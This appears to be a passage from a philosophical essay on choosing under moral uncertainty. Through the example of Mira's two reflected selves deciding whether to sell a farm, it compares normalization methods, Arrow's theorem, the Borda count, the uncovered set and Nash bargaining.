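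Max-mean and mean-min normalization fail this test. Suppose a fearful self gives nine options a utility of 1 and a tenth option 0, while a hopeful self gives the nine options 0 and the tenth 1. One list is the other turned upside down, so equal influence should mean equal ranges. The gap between the best option and the mean is 0.1 for the fearful self and 0.9 for the hopeful one, so max-mean normalization makes the fearful self's range nine times as large as the hopeful self's. Mean-min normalization makes the hopeful self's range nine times as large as the fearful self's.

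The range method treats these two selves equally, but has trouble with two other kinds of view. A *bipolar* theory puts nearly all options at one of two levels, such as forbidden and permitted. An *outlier* theory rates most options about the same and a few as extremely good or bad. In the paper's example, Sophie has 1 percent confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99 percent in a utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying.

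Under range normalization, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as the full difference between those two extremes is on the utilitarian one. If Sophie's family has four members, saving them is worth about one five-billionth of that difference. She therefore shouldn't lie, even if her confidence in absolutism were 0.000001 percent.

Variance normalization reduces the bipolar theory's influence, as do the other two methods that use every option, but perhaps not by enough to change what Sophie should do. Suppose the absolutist theory forbids half of all options, and one option in a million reaches each utilitarian extreme while the rest lie close to the middle. Equalizing the variances makes a lie as bad as the loss of about 28 million lives, instead of 20 billion. If Sophie has 1 percent confidence in the absolutist theory, lying still carries an expected loss of about 280,000 lives, so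 she shouldn't lie to save four. Using the average distance from the median lowers the expected loss to 400 lives, but she still shouldn't lie. The example is therefore a good reason to reject the range method, though it gives less support to the alternatives.

### Distance from indifference

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also give two formal arguments. In one, they treat a self's utilities as the coordinates of a point, with one axis for each option. If a self is indifferent between all the options, its point lies on the line where all the coordinates are equal, and the self has no influence on any choice. They therefore measure a self's influence by the distance from its point to the nearest point on this line.

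For both of Mira's selves, the nearest point on the line gives every option a utility of 0.5. Self 1 differs from that point by 0.5 on options a and d, and Self 2 differs by 0.5 on all four. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is 0.707 for Self 1 and 1 for Self 2. To make the distances equal, Mira has to set k at 0.707, as in variance normalization.

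The two methods always agree, because the Euclidean distance from the line is the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the number of options. The paper's proof mistakenly equates the distance with the standard deviation. This is harmless as long as all the selves rate the same options, since it changes every distance by the same factor.

We can also measure distance in other ways. If we add up the differences without squaring them, Self 1 is at a distance of 1 and Self 2 at a distance of 2, so k is 0.5, the same as when we use the average distance from the median. If we count only the largest difference, both selves are at a distance of 0.5, so k is 1, the same as in range normalization.

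These three distances belong to a family. We get each member by raising the differences to some power n, adding them up and taking the nth root. When n is 1, this gives the plain sum, and when n is 2, it gives the Euclidean distance. As n grows without limit, only the largest difference counts. For Mira, k equals 2 to the power of −1/n, so she should keep the farm if n is above about 2.4 and sell it if n is below that.

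Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord grant that the Euclidean distance isn't obviously the right one. They favor it partly because it is the only distance in the family that treats all directions in the space alike. But a direction in this space is a pattern of gains and losses across the options, and it isn't clear why Mira should care about treating all such patterns alike. The argument seems to narrow the choice to a family of methods, but not to a single method.

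### Voting power

Their other argument comes from voting theory, where a voter's power is the chance that their vote decides the result if all combinations of the other votes are equally likely. The analogue for a self is the effect of very slightly raising its probability when we know nothing about the person's other probabilities.

Suppose option A is better than option B by an amount t for one self, and Mira increases this self's probability by a tiny amount p. This changes her ranking of A and B only if B was ahead by less than about p × t. If B's lead is about equally likely to take any small value, the chance of a change is proportional to t. The self's expected gain is this chance multiplied by t, so it is proportional to t².

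If we average over all pairs of options, equalizing the selves' mean absolute differences gives them an equal chance of changing the decision. Equalizing their mean squared differences gives them equal expected gains, and this is variance normalization, because the mean squared difference is twice the variance. So Mira is indifferent between a and c if equal say means an equal chance of changing the decision, but should sell the farm if it means an equal expected gain.

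The paper favors counting gains, because getting one's way about a pinprick matters less than getting one's way about a million deaths. But counting gains needs a common unit, and the selves don't share one. The paper therefore requires the person to measure influence on the same scale they use to choose. Variance normalization is the only method that meets this requirement and also equalizes the gains.

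The argument is ingenious, but its assumptions don't fit Mira very well. The proof assumes that the person's starting point favors no option over any other, and that whether one option is available is independent of which others are. It also averages over every way the person's confidence might be divided, whereas Mira knows that her two selves have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A slightly higher probability for Self 1 would change her choice only if she were already very close to a tie, so equal influence on average doesn't give these two selves equal influence over her decision about the farm.

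In 1988, Samuel Merrill proposed the same rescaling for elections, but for a different reason. Accurate Democracy's *Standard-Score Voting System* explains that he wanted to reward honest ballots. Suppose a voter's utilities for four candidates are 100, 70, 50 and 0. If the election adds up raw ratings, the voter does best by exaggerating them to 100, 100, 0 and 0. If every ballot is rescaled to the same variance, the honest ballot does better, because ratings in the middle reduce its variance and so the rescaling stretches it more. This advantage doesn't apply to Mira, since her selves don't fill in ballots and can't misreport their utilities.

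### Axioms for the range method

Several economists have defended range normalization with theorems. They use the name *relative utilitarianism* for rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adding them up. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved that this is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow required that a society's ranking of two options depend only on how its members rank those two. The main change in the weakened version is that the society's ranking may also depend on how strongly its members feel.

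The paper opens with an argument that some such change is unavoidable. If our only evidence is people's preferences, a claim that one person prefers x to y more strongly than another does must be based on how both rank x and y against other options. Likewise, any method that calculates k from the selves' utilities makes k depend on how a and c compare with the other options, so changing those options can change k.

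*Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) derives the same rule by adding three conditions to Harsanyi's theorem. Harsanyi's conditions imply that each person has a weight, but the weights can depend on everyone's preferences. A society could give extra weight to a person whose preferences are unusual, or less weight to one whose tastes it considers bad. The *separability* condition requires the rate at which society trades off two people's interests to depend only on those two people's preferences, which rules out extra weight for unusual preferences.

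An option is redundant if everyone considers it exactly as good as some gamble over the other options. *Invariance* requires that the rate stay the same if people change their minds only about which gambles the redundant options match. Given separability, this makes each person's weight constant, so society can't give someone less weight for having bad taste. *Anonymity*, which requires that society treat everyone alike, then makes the weights equal.

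Invariance gives Mira a good reason to prefer the range method to the variance method. Suppose her list includes a fifth option that both selves find exactly as good as a coin toss between a and c, so that Self 1 gives it 0.75 and Self 2 gives it 0.5. She could already toss that coin, so the option adds nothing to what she can achieve. It leaves both ranges unchanged but raises the variance method's k from 0.707 to 0.742. With two such options, k is 0.764, and by that method she should keep the farm.

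The theorem doesn't cover Mira's case because it requires at least three people, no two with the same preferences, and more than six times as many options as people. Because no two people can have the same preferences, she also can't represent her probabilities by imagining six copies of Self 1 and four of Self 2. She has to apply the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 separately, after the rescaling.

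Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, need only one condition beyond Harsanyi's. If two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between two gambles, and everyone else is indifferent, then society should be indifferent too. They measure the strength of a person's preference by the shift in probability from that person's worst outcome to their best that would matter to them as much. This measure treats the difference between a person's best and worst outcomes as equally important for everyone.

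Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this is a moral judgment, which treats people as equally capable of well-being whether or not they are. The judgment is reasonable for citizens. But for Mira it amounts to assuming that k is 1, so it can't also be her reason for believing that k is 1.

### Duplicate and added options

The variance method also has a problem with options that differ only trivially. Suppose Mira notices that she could keep the farm idle with the gate open or shut. If she lists these as separate options, option d counts twice. Self 1's standard deviation rises to 0.374 and Self 2's falls to 0.490, so k becomes 0.764. Option c now beats a by 0.606 to 0.6, so by this method Mira should keep the farm, even though neither self cares about the gate.

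The same change raises k from 0.75 to 0.833 when she uses the mean absolute difference, and from 0.5 to 0.75 when she uses the distance from the median. Only the range method is unaffected, because repeating a utility can't change the highest or lowest one.

Adding an option that Mira would never choose can also change how the range method ranks the others. Suppose she could sell the farm at half its price to the one neighbor her family wanted to keep out, and give the money away. Self 1 values this at 0.5, like any other gift of that size. Self 2 thinks it much worse than an ordinary sale and gives it −1. Both selves prefer option a, so Mira will never choose the new option. But it doubles Self 2's range, which lowers k to 0.5 and makes a beat c by 0.6 to 0.5, so Mira now has a reason to break the promise just because she could break it in a worse way.

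*Moral Uncertainty* answers the problem of duplicates with a *measure* over options, which gives each option a size so that the sizes add up to 1. If a, b, c and d each have size a quarter, the two versions of d share a quarter between them. As long as Mira weights each option by its size, k stays at 0.707 however finely she divides the options.

This removes the inconsistency, but only if something determines the sizes. Suppose a and d are the same size, and so are b and c. Then k is the square root of the share of the total that a and d make up together. If that share is 50 percent, k is 0.707, but if it is more than about 56 percent, Mira should keep the farm. It is hard to imagine what could show that the right share is 50 percent and not 57.

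### Normalizing one decision or all of them

So far Mira has rescaled the selves' utilities within a single decision, which is *narrow* normalization. Lockhart proposed the range method in this form, and Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, raised several objections to it, including that the ranking of two options depends on what else is available. If a and c are Mira's only options, Self 1's range is 0.5 and Self 2's is 1, so k is 0.5 and she should sell. If b and d are also available, k is 1 and she should keep the farm, although she would choose neither b nor d.

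When there are only two options, all the narrow methods give the same answer. Each self prefers one of the two or is indifferent, and rescaling makes every preference equally strong. The choice becomes a vote weighted by each self's probability. With two selves, Mira follows the more likely one, however much more the other has at stake.

Votes of this kind can go in a circle. Suppose three equally likely selves rank selling the farm, keeping it and leasing it to the clinic as follows:

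| Self | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self A | sell | keep | lease |
| Self B | keep | lease | sell |
| Self C | lease | sell | keep |

If Mira chooses between selling and keeping, selling wins by two selves to one. Keeping beats leasing by the same margin, and leasing beats selling. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord use probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to show that this cycle can arise even when the selves aren't equally likely. Every narrow method produces the cycle, because the methods all agree when there are only two options.

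Sepielli also objects that Lockhart's rule can lead to a series of choices that is worse than another according to every theory. Suppose Mira first chooses between a and c alone, and takes a. Later she chooses between f, which gives Self 1 a further 0.6, g, which gives Self 2 a further 0.9, and h, which costs Self 1 0.4, with no other effects. Self 1's range is now 1 and Self 2's is 0.9, so g scores 0.4 and f scores 0.36, and she takes g. If utilities add up across the decisions, Self 1 ends with 1 and Self 2 with 0.9. If she had chosen c and then f, Self 1 would have had 1.1 and Self 2 would have had 1. Each choice satisfied the Pareto condition, but the two together violated it because she changed k between them.

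*Broad* normalization avoids this by rescaling once, across all the decisions a person might face. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord favor it and would equalize the expected variance across those decisions. Broad normalization also allows a decision to matter more to one self than to another, as lying seems to matter more to a Kantian than to a utilitarian.

The effect on Mira could be large. Suppose she expects to face a hundred decisions, and only the one about the farm affects the promise. If Self 1 has as much at stake in each of the others as in the farm decision, Self 2's average variance is a hundredth of its variance in the farm decision, while Self 1's is unchanged. So k rises tenfold, to 7.07, and she should keep the farm. Accurate Democracy describes a similar effect in voting, where deciding many policies at once gives people more power over the issues they care about most and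 less over the rest.

But the result depends on which other decisions Mira expects to face. If Self 1's variance in each of them is only a hundredth of its variance in this one, k is about 1. If Self 1 has nothing at stake in them, k is 0.707 again. She therefore needs to know how likely she is to face each set of options, which is another kind of measure.

Using her current probabilities would cause a new problem, because they change as she acts. Once she has sold the farm, she can expect few further decisions about the promise. Self 2's average variance then falls, k rises, and by her new standard she may wish she hadn't sold. The authors therefore propose using the probabilities a person would have started with before having any evidence. These don't change, but hardly anyone could say what theirs are. The authors accept this because they want to explain what makes a choice correct, and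 they leave how to find that choice for later.

*Moral Uncertainty*, which shares two authors with the paper, tentatively prefers narrow normalization because people can use it. It responds to the worry about circular preferences by questioning whether someone with them can really be exploited through a series of trades. Even if that is right, both of Mira's selves lose something from her two decisions without anyone exploiting her. The broad version seems better in principle, but she can't use it to choose between a and c without the probabilities it requires.

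A measure helps with some utilities that have no upper or lower limit. If each added happy person makes the world better by the same amount, there is no best option and the range is infinite. The variance can still be finite if very high values are rare enough. For example, if options worth 1, 2, 3 and so on have sizes of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the variance is 2. But if options worth 2, 4, 8 and so on have sizes of 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on, the mean is 4 and the variance is infinite. Scaling such a self down to a finite variance would take away all its influence. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, points out that some serious theories also give certain outcomes infinite value, such as a world with infinitely many happy inhabitants. If any option with a positive size leads to such a world, even the mean isn't finite.

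### Whether a theory can be treated unfairly

Equal say is a principle of fairness, and Sepielli objects that fairness is owed to people, not to theories. If a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, giving it more influence misrepresents it. *Moral Uncertainty* accepts this as an objection to using normalization to discover how theories really compare. It replies that some theories may not be comparable at all. In that case, the stakes aren't higher according to one theory than another, and someone who still has to choose needs a scale that doesn't favor any of them.

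Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord suggest that someone might also want to normalize comparable theories, to stop an extreme one from determining the decision. Suppose a person is 99.9999 percent confident in utilitarianism and puts the rest of their confidence in a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both views value a life equally, the person should refuse to lie even to save billions of people. Equalizing the variances of the two views can prevent this.

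Baker argues that this adjustment isn't worth making, because it makes the averaging rule insensitive to what is at stake. The usual reason for averaging, instead of following the most likely theory, is that much more may be at stake under an unlikely one. If Mira knows that one self really does have more to lose, scaling down its utilities discards the information that averaging was supposed to use.

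The objection applies to Mira if she knows anything about how she would come to be Self 2. The ordinary Self 2 and the amplified version, who finds the promise more solemn, have identical utilities, so every statistical method gives them the same k. If Mira can tell which version is more likely, she should give that evidence more weight than the spread of the utilities.

If she has no such evidence, giving the selves equal say can at least keep an arbitrary choice of unit from determining her decision. As with fair lotteries, she has more reason to want fairness between the selves if chance determines which one she would become on reflection than if one of them is a mistaken guess about who she would become. But she would still have to decide whether fairness means equal ranges, which means keeping the farm, or equal variances, which means selling it.

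## When the selves only rank the options

Mira can't equalize her selves' ranges or variances unless each self has some view about how far apart the options are, and some reflected selves may have none. *Moral Uncertainty* gives Kant's ethics as a plausible example. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes little sense to ask which gap is larger. Self 2 might likewise hold that keeping the farm is better than selling it, but have no view about gambles that put the farm at risk. Its numbers in Mira's table would then show only the order in which it ranks the options.

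Suppose both selves only rank the options. Self 1 puts a first, then b and c together, then d. Self 2 puts c and d together, above a and b. Mira can treat the selves as voters, weight each one's vote by its probability, and borrow from voting theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces that theory to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century.

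### Arrow's theorem

Mira wants a rule that turns her selves' rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. Around 1950, Kenneth Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all five of his conditions, each of which looks reasonable.

First, the rule must work for any rankings the selves might have, since Mira doesn't know in advance where reflection would lead. Second, the overall ranking must be complete and transitive, so that it compares every pair of options and never goes in a circle. Third, the rule must satisfy a Pareto condition that is weaker than Harsanyi's because it applies only when every self strictly prefers one option to the other. A rule can easily violate even this weaker condition by accident. *Accounting for Context* (2026) identifies a class of rules that violate it if the context can change the weights of rival theories arbitrarily.

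The fourth condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives. The overall ranking of two options must depend only on how each self ranks those two, so Mira's choice between selling and keeping the farm can't depend on how the selves rank leasing it. Finally, there must be no dictator, meaning a self whose strict preferences prevail whatever the others prefer.

To see why the conditions conflict, suppose that Self 1 prefers selling to keeping, Self 2 prefers keeping to selling, and the rule ranks selling above keeping. By independence, it must do so wherever the selves rank leasing. Now suppose Self 1 ranks the options sell, keep, lease, and Self 2 ranks them keep, lease, sell. The rule still ranks selling above keeping, and it ranks keeping above leasing because both selves do. By transitivity, it must rank selling above leasing. But only Self 1 prefers selling to leasing, so by independence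 the rule must follow Self 1 on that pair whenever Self 1 prefers selling and Self 2 prefers leasing.

Similar steps extend the result to every pair, and Self 1 becomes a dictator. If the rule had put keeping first, Self 2 would have become the dictator. Treating selling and keeping as equally good doesn't help, because selling would still rank above leasing.

With more than two selves, the proof starts with a group whose members, when they agree on how to rank any two options, determine the overall ranking of that pair even if all the other selves disagree. By the Pareto condition, all the selves together form such a group. We then split the group in two and give the two parts and the remaining selves rankings that form a majority cycle. The overall ranking can stay transitive only if one part gets its way on a pair where everyone else disagrees with it, and that part can then decide every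 pair. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single self who decides every pair.

Mira can't avoid the theorem by using the selves' probabilities, because the same argument applies to any fixed probabilities, however her rule uses them. Drawing lots would avoid the theorem, which covers only rules that don't involve chance. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which applies the theorem to moral theories as voters, considers this option and finds serious problems with it. One problem for Mira is that a lottery between her selves' favorite options can miss a good compromise.

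### Why measured utilities don't help by themselves

In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's theorem holds even when the selves have full utility functions rather than just rankings, as long as we can't compare the utilities of different selves. This means that changing any one self's zero or unit must not affect the overall ranking. In this version, independence requires the overall ranking of two options to depend only on the selves' utilities for those two.

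Self 1 gives a and c utilities of 1 and 0.5, but we could rescale these to 100 and 0. With only two options, any two numbers in the same order represent the preference equally well. A utility function contains more information than a ranking only because we can use it to compare gaps between options, which requires at least three options. A rule that uses only two options at a time can therefore depend only on how each self orders them, so Arrow's theorem applies.

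Range and variance normalization avoid the theorem only by giving up independence, since they let b and d affect the comparison between a and c. A value of k based on the content of the selves' values avoids it by fixing the two units relative to each other. We can then no longer rescale each self separately, and the weighted sum can compare a with c regardless of the other options.

### The Borda count

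William MacAskill proposed giving up independence for rankings too by using a version of Borda's voting rule. For each self, an option gets one point for every option ranked below it and half a point for every option tied with it. Mira then averages each option's points across the selves, weighting each self by its probability.

| Option | Self 1's points | Self 2's points | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
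| a: sell, give everything | 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| b: sell, give half | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| c: keep, give away the income | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| d: keep idle | 0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Option a wins narrowly, so Mira should sell. Self 1's points happen to be three times its utilities in the original table, and Self 2's are twice its utilities plus half a point. So the count gives the same result as a weighted sum with k at two thirds, although neither ranking contains information about k.

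*Moral Uncertainty* supports the Borda count with the case of Julia, a judge who can convict a man she believes innocent, order a retrial or acquit him. An angry crowd will riot if she acquits. She has 35 percent confidence in a view that ranks the options, from best to worst, as convict, retrial, acquit. She has 34 percent in one that ranks them retrial, acquit, convict, and 31 percent in one that ranks them acquit, retrial, convict. If she follows the view she thinks most likely, she convicts, even though she is certain that a retrial is at least second best. On the Borda count, the retrial scores 1.34, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70.

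The retrial would also win a head-to-head vote against either alternative. Many voting theorists think a rule should always choose such an option when there is one. Rules that do so are called Condorcet methods. The book rejects these methods because they violate *updating consistency*, the condition that raising one's confidence in a theory shouldn't make the result worse by that theory's standards.

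Its example is a commander with five moral views and four plans for getting aid through enemy territory. One Condorcet method chooses the plan whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, which at first is arming her soldiers more heavily. When her confidence in the fifth view rises from 1/16 to 1/4, the method switches to bombing a munitions factory, even though the fifth view ranks bombing below the heavier arms. Hervé Moulin proved that every Condorcet method has a flaw of this kind. The Borda count doesn't, because more confidence in a view only gives more weight to the points that view assigns.

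Other ways of awarding points by rank also satisfy updating consistency. The book singles out Borda's with a further condition, *cancellation*, which says that if each option is as likely to be better than any other as to be worse, all the options are equally good. Someone might object that if one self ranks three options x, y, z and an equally likely self ranks them z, y, x, then y is best because it is a compromise. The book replies that this preference for the middle is like risk aversion, and a person who is neutral about risk when they can average values should be neutral here too. I don't find this convincing as a defense of the Borda count, since neutrality about risk applies to amounts of value, and here we have only ranks. But the objection is also unsupported, because we can't tell from the rankings whether y is nearly as good as each self's favorite or nearly as bad as its last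 choice.

Gustafsson's objection to My Favourite Theory also applies to the Borda count, which becomes a vote weighted by probability when there are only two options.

### Splitting an option

Suppose Mira again counts keeping the farm idle as two options, one with the gate open and one with it shut. For Self 1, a now gets 4 points and c gets 2.5. For Self 2, a still gets 0.5 and c gets 3. Option a scores 2.6 and c scores 2.7, so she should keep the farm. *Moral Uncertainty* describes a similar reversal, suggested by Graham Oddie, in which the best response to a runaway trolley depends on whether the switch can be flipped both left and right.

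The book's remedy is again to give each option a size. For each self, an option's score is then the total size of the options that self ranks below it minus the total size of those it ranks above it. If a, b, c and d each have size 0.25, a beats c by 0.25 to 0.2. If the two versions of d share its 0.25, the result doesn't change.

But the result still depends on the size of d. If d's share of the total is s, a's lead over c is 0.2 − 0.6s, whatever the sizes of the other options. So Mira should sell if d takes up less than a third of the total and keep the farm if it takes up more, even though she would never leave the farm idle when she could give away its income.

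Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, also criticizes the Borda count for being too sensitive to near-duplicates and to options that everyone considers worse than another option. He proposes weighting the options based on the voters' rankings. If Mira gave d no weight because c is at least as good for both selves and better for one, a would win.

Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, doubts that any principled way to assign the sizes avoids very implausible practical results. He also thinks that the count's sensitivity to other options makes sense only if ranks are a rough guide to hidden differences in value. If a self places many options between x and y, that may be evidence of a large difference in value between them, but a self that really only ranks the options has no such hidden difference.

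### The uncovered set

Tarsney's own proposal uses head-to-head votes. One option beats another if the selves who prefer it have more total probability than the selves who prefer the other. *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games* defines an option z as *covering* y if z beats y and everything that y beats. Tarsney's proposal lets a person choose any option in the uncovered set, which contains every option that no other option covers. To handle ties, Tarsney uses Richard McKelvey's version of covering, which also requires that every option that beats z beats y.

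In Mira's case, a beats and covers every other option, so she should sell. Counting d twice makes no difference. But when there are only two selves, the uncovered set always follows the likelier self's ranking and uses the other's only to break ties. It still avoids the counting problem of My Favourite Theory. If Self 1 splits into two selves who favor different diseases, both still prefer selling to keeping, and together they still outvote Self 2.

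With three selves, the rule can give a different answer. Suppose the three are equally likely and rank the options as before: sell, keep, lease; keep, lease, sell; and lease, sell, keep. Their majority votes form a cycle, so no option covers another and Mira may choose any of them. The Borda count also gives a three-way tie. Suppose Mira could also keep the farm idle, which each self ranks just below keeping it in use. Keeping the farm in use covers this new option, so the uncovered set stays the same. But the new option breaks the Borda tie, even though every self prefers keeping the farm in use. The scores become 2 for keeping the farm in use, 5/3 for selling, 4/3 for leasing and 1 for keeping it idle.

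In exchange for this stability, the rule often leaves the choice open. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) lists the twelve possible patterns of head-to-head results and relative margins in which none of three candidates beats both others. In nine of them, McKelvey's set keeps all three candidates. This is a weakness in an election that needs a winner, but it may suit Mira if her selves' rankings don't determine an answer.

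The uncovered set also does better than the other Condorcet method in the commander's case. At first the set contains every plan except making no special preparations. After her confidence in the fifth view rises, it contains every plan except bombing the factory. This replaces the fifth view's third choice with its favorite, which is an improvement by that view's standards, although one case doesn't show that the rule always works this well.

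### Selves that rank, measure or forbid

So far both selves have only ranked the options. Mira could easily have one self that measures differences in value, another that only ranks, and a third that forbids some acts and permits the rest. Tarsney argues that such differences of structure are a problem in their own right. A rule that suits one kind of self may ignore information that another provides, or not apply to it at all. Moral views can also assign infinite values, or have several dimensions of value that don't reduce to one, and common-sense morality seems to combine precise comparisons, rough ones and constraints.

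MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively recommend converting every ranking into Borda scores, then scaling those scores to have the same variance as the utilities of selves that measure how much better one option is than another. If some selves already share a scale, Mira rescales them as a group to keep them comparable with each other.

Suppose Self 1 measures as before, and Self 2 simply forbids selling. Self 2's scores have two levels, just like its utilities in the original table, so k is again 0.707 and Mira should sell. But if Self 2's probability were 0.42 instead of 0.40, she should keep the farm. The method treats the prohibition as a finite loss that a large enough gain to the charity can outweigh, which isn't what Self 2 believes. Treating a sale as infinitely bad would be closer to its view, but then even a tiny probability of Self 2 would rule out selling.

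Tarsney objects that the method adds information that isn't in the rankings. He imagines ten selves who face a million options and agree on which hundred are worth considering. Nine of them rank the bad options in detail, and the tenth considers them all equally bad. The tenth self's scores vary much less, so equalizing the variances makes each step in its ranking count about 58 times as much as a step in the others. Tarsney concludes that this self would get its favorite option even if the self had a probability of only 1 percent. This conclusion is too strong, because the other nine could outweigh it if they agreed. Still, being indifferent among options that nobody would choose is a bad reason to give a self more influence.

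Mira could instead use only the selves' rankings, or only which options each self permits. This requires no made-up information, but it can make every self worse off. In one of Tarsney's examples, three equally likely selves face three decisions. In each decision, one option gives two of the selves 1 unit each, and the other gives 10 units to the third self, who is a different self each time. If the majority always wins, every self ends up with 2 units, instead of the 10 each would get if the minority always won.

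Tarsney tentatively favors a two-stage procedure. A person first groups the theories that call for the same rule and combines each group by that rule, then combines the results using only the structure that all the theories share. In his example, Betty can save five people by firing on a runaway truck, but this would kill its innocent driver and destroy its cargo of great art. She has 30 percent confidence in a theory that counts only pleasure, on which she should fire, and 30 percent in one that also values beauty, on which she shouldn't. She gives 25 percent to a view that requires her to fire and 15 percent to one that forbids it. If she adds up the probability that each act is permissible, firing wins by 55 percent to 45. But the first two theories share a scale, and more is at stake on the second. Combining them therefore favors not firing, so their joint 60 percent counts toward not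 firing in the second stage, where it wins by 75 percent to 25.

*Moral Uncertainty* considers a similar procedure and rejects it because losing confidence in a theory can help that theory's favorite option, which violates updating consistency. Suppose a person has 4/9 confidence in a theory that only ranks x, y and z, in that order. Two other theories share a scale. One, with 2/9, gives the options 20, 10 and 0, and the other, with 3/9, gives them 0, 10 and 20. Combined, these two favor z and outweigh the first theory, so z wins. But if the person loses all confidence in the theory that gives x 20, and the other two keep their relative probabilities, x wins.

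Tarsney replies that the book's own method has the same fault. Suppose two theories share a scale and both prefer x to y by 1 unit. The first, with a probability of 0.3, also considers a third option a billion units worse. The second has a probability of 0.4. Another theory, on a separate scale and with a probability of 0.3, prefers y. The terrible option greatly increases the variance of the first two theories, so rescaling leaves them almost no influence on the choice between x and y, and y wins. If the person gives up the first theory, x wins, even though that theory favored x. So updating consistency gives Mira no clear reason to prefer the book's method to Tarsney's.

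Suppose Self 1 values leasing the farm to the clinic at 0.95, against 1 for selling it and giving everything away, and Self 2, which forbids selling, permits the lease. The two selves have different structures, so the first stage of Tarsney's procedure has nothing to combine. In the second stage, Self 1 counts only as permitting its favorite option, and selling wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Mira would break the promise for a gain of only 0.05 on Self 1's scale. On MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's method, she would lease the farm, because Self 1's small loss stays small after the rescaling, even if the number representing Self 2's prohibition is arbitrary.

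## Bargaining among the selves and multiplying their utilities

If Self 1 and Self 2 were two people who co-owned the farm, they could agree to lease it to the clinic without working out how much the promise matters compared with the charity. In 1950 John Nash proposed a formula for the outcome of a fair bargain. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies a weighted version of this formula to rival moral theories, and that version works the same way for reflected selves.

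### The Nash product

The formula needs a *disagreement point*, which is what each self gets if the selves fail to agree. Let g₁ and g₂ be the selves' gains over that point. Mira considers only options that leave neither self worse off than disagreement, and chooses the one with the largest value of

g₁^0.6 × g₂^0.4.

The exponents are the selves' probabilities. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, she would make the same choice by maximizing 0.6 log g₁ + 0.4 log g₂, which is still a probability-weighted average, but of the logarithms of the gains. Logarithms rise steeply near zero and then flatten out, so this average favors options that give every self a reasonable gain.

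The relative scale, k, doesn't affect how the options rank. Multiplying Self 2's utilities by k multiplies its gain from every option by k, and so every option's product by k^0.4. Moving a self's zero point doesn't affect the ranking either, because a gain is a difference between two utilities.

Suppose that if the selves fail to agree, each gets its worst outcome, which has a utility of 0. Options a and b give Self 2 no gain and option d gives Self 1 none, so all three have a product of zero. Option c has the highest product, about 0.66, but a lottery between a and c does slightly better. If Mira takes a with probability q and c otherwise, Self 1's expected utility is 0.5 + 0.5q and Self 2's is 1 − q. The product peaks at about 0.67 when q is 0.2, so she should take a with a probability of 20 percent and c with a probability of 80 percent.

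The improvement is small, but allowing lotteries matters a great deal. If Self 1's probability is p, and p is at least one half, the best lottery sells the farm with probability 2p − 1, so Mira becomes almost certain to sell as p approaches 1. If she refuses to gamble, selling (option a) has a product of zero, and she would have to keep the farm even if Self 2's probability were one in a million. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by counting every lottery over the options as an option.

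### Nash's axioms

Nash showed that only one solution satisfies the four conditions listed in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025). *Scale invariance* requires that rescaling a bargainer's utilities not change the result. *Pareto optimality* rules out a result if some alternative is better for one bargainer and no worse for the others. *Symmetry* requires that bargainers with the same utilities and the same disagreement point end up equally well off. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that removing an outcome the bargainers wouldn't have chosen not change the result. Arrow's condition of the same name concerns changes in preferences, not in the list of options.

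Pareto optimality is appropriate for reflected selves whatever their probabilities represent. Scale invariance is appropriate for Mira if she knows only what is in her table, or if there is no fact about k to know, but it is a mistake if she knows more. For example, if she learned that Self 2 had come to find the promise twice as solemn, she would have a reason to keep the farm, but the Nash product would not reflect it.

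The symmetry axiom needs adapting because the selves aren't equally likely. Mira could imagine ten bargainers, six copies of Self 1 and four of Self 2. The product of their ten gains is g₁^6 × g₂^4, which is the tenth power of the weighted product, so the same option maximizes both. But Nash's axioms don't imply that a self with a probability of 0.6 should have six of the ten bargainers.

The fourth condition is the most disputed. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested in 1957 that changing the best outcome a bargainer could hope for also changes what the bargainer aspires to, and perhaps which result is fair. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find a weaker condition more compelling. It covers only options that are Pareto dominated, meaning that another option is better for some bargainer and no worse for the rest. In their example, Abdullah awards grants and is unsure whether animals matter. One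 applicant proposes to inject rats with many randomly chosen chemicals in the hope of learning about migraine. Other applications are better whether or not animals matter, so this one shouldn't affect how he chooses among the rest.

### Choosing the disagreement point

The Nash product satisfies even this weaker condition only if the disagreement point stays fixed, and in Mira's case it may change. Option d, keeping the farm idle, is Pareto dominated by c, but it is the only option worth 0 to Self 1. Removing it raises Self 1's worst outcome to 0.5, and the best lottery then gives a 60 percent chance of selling the farm instead of 20 percent.

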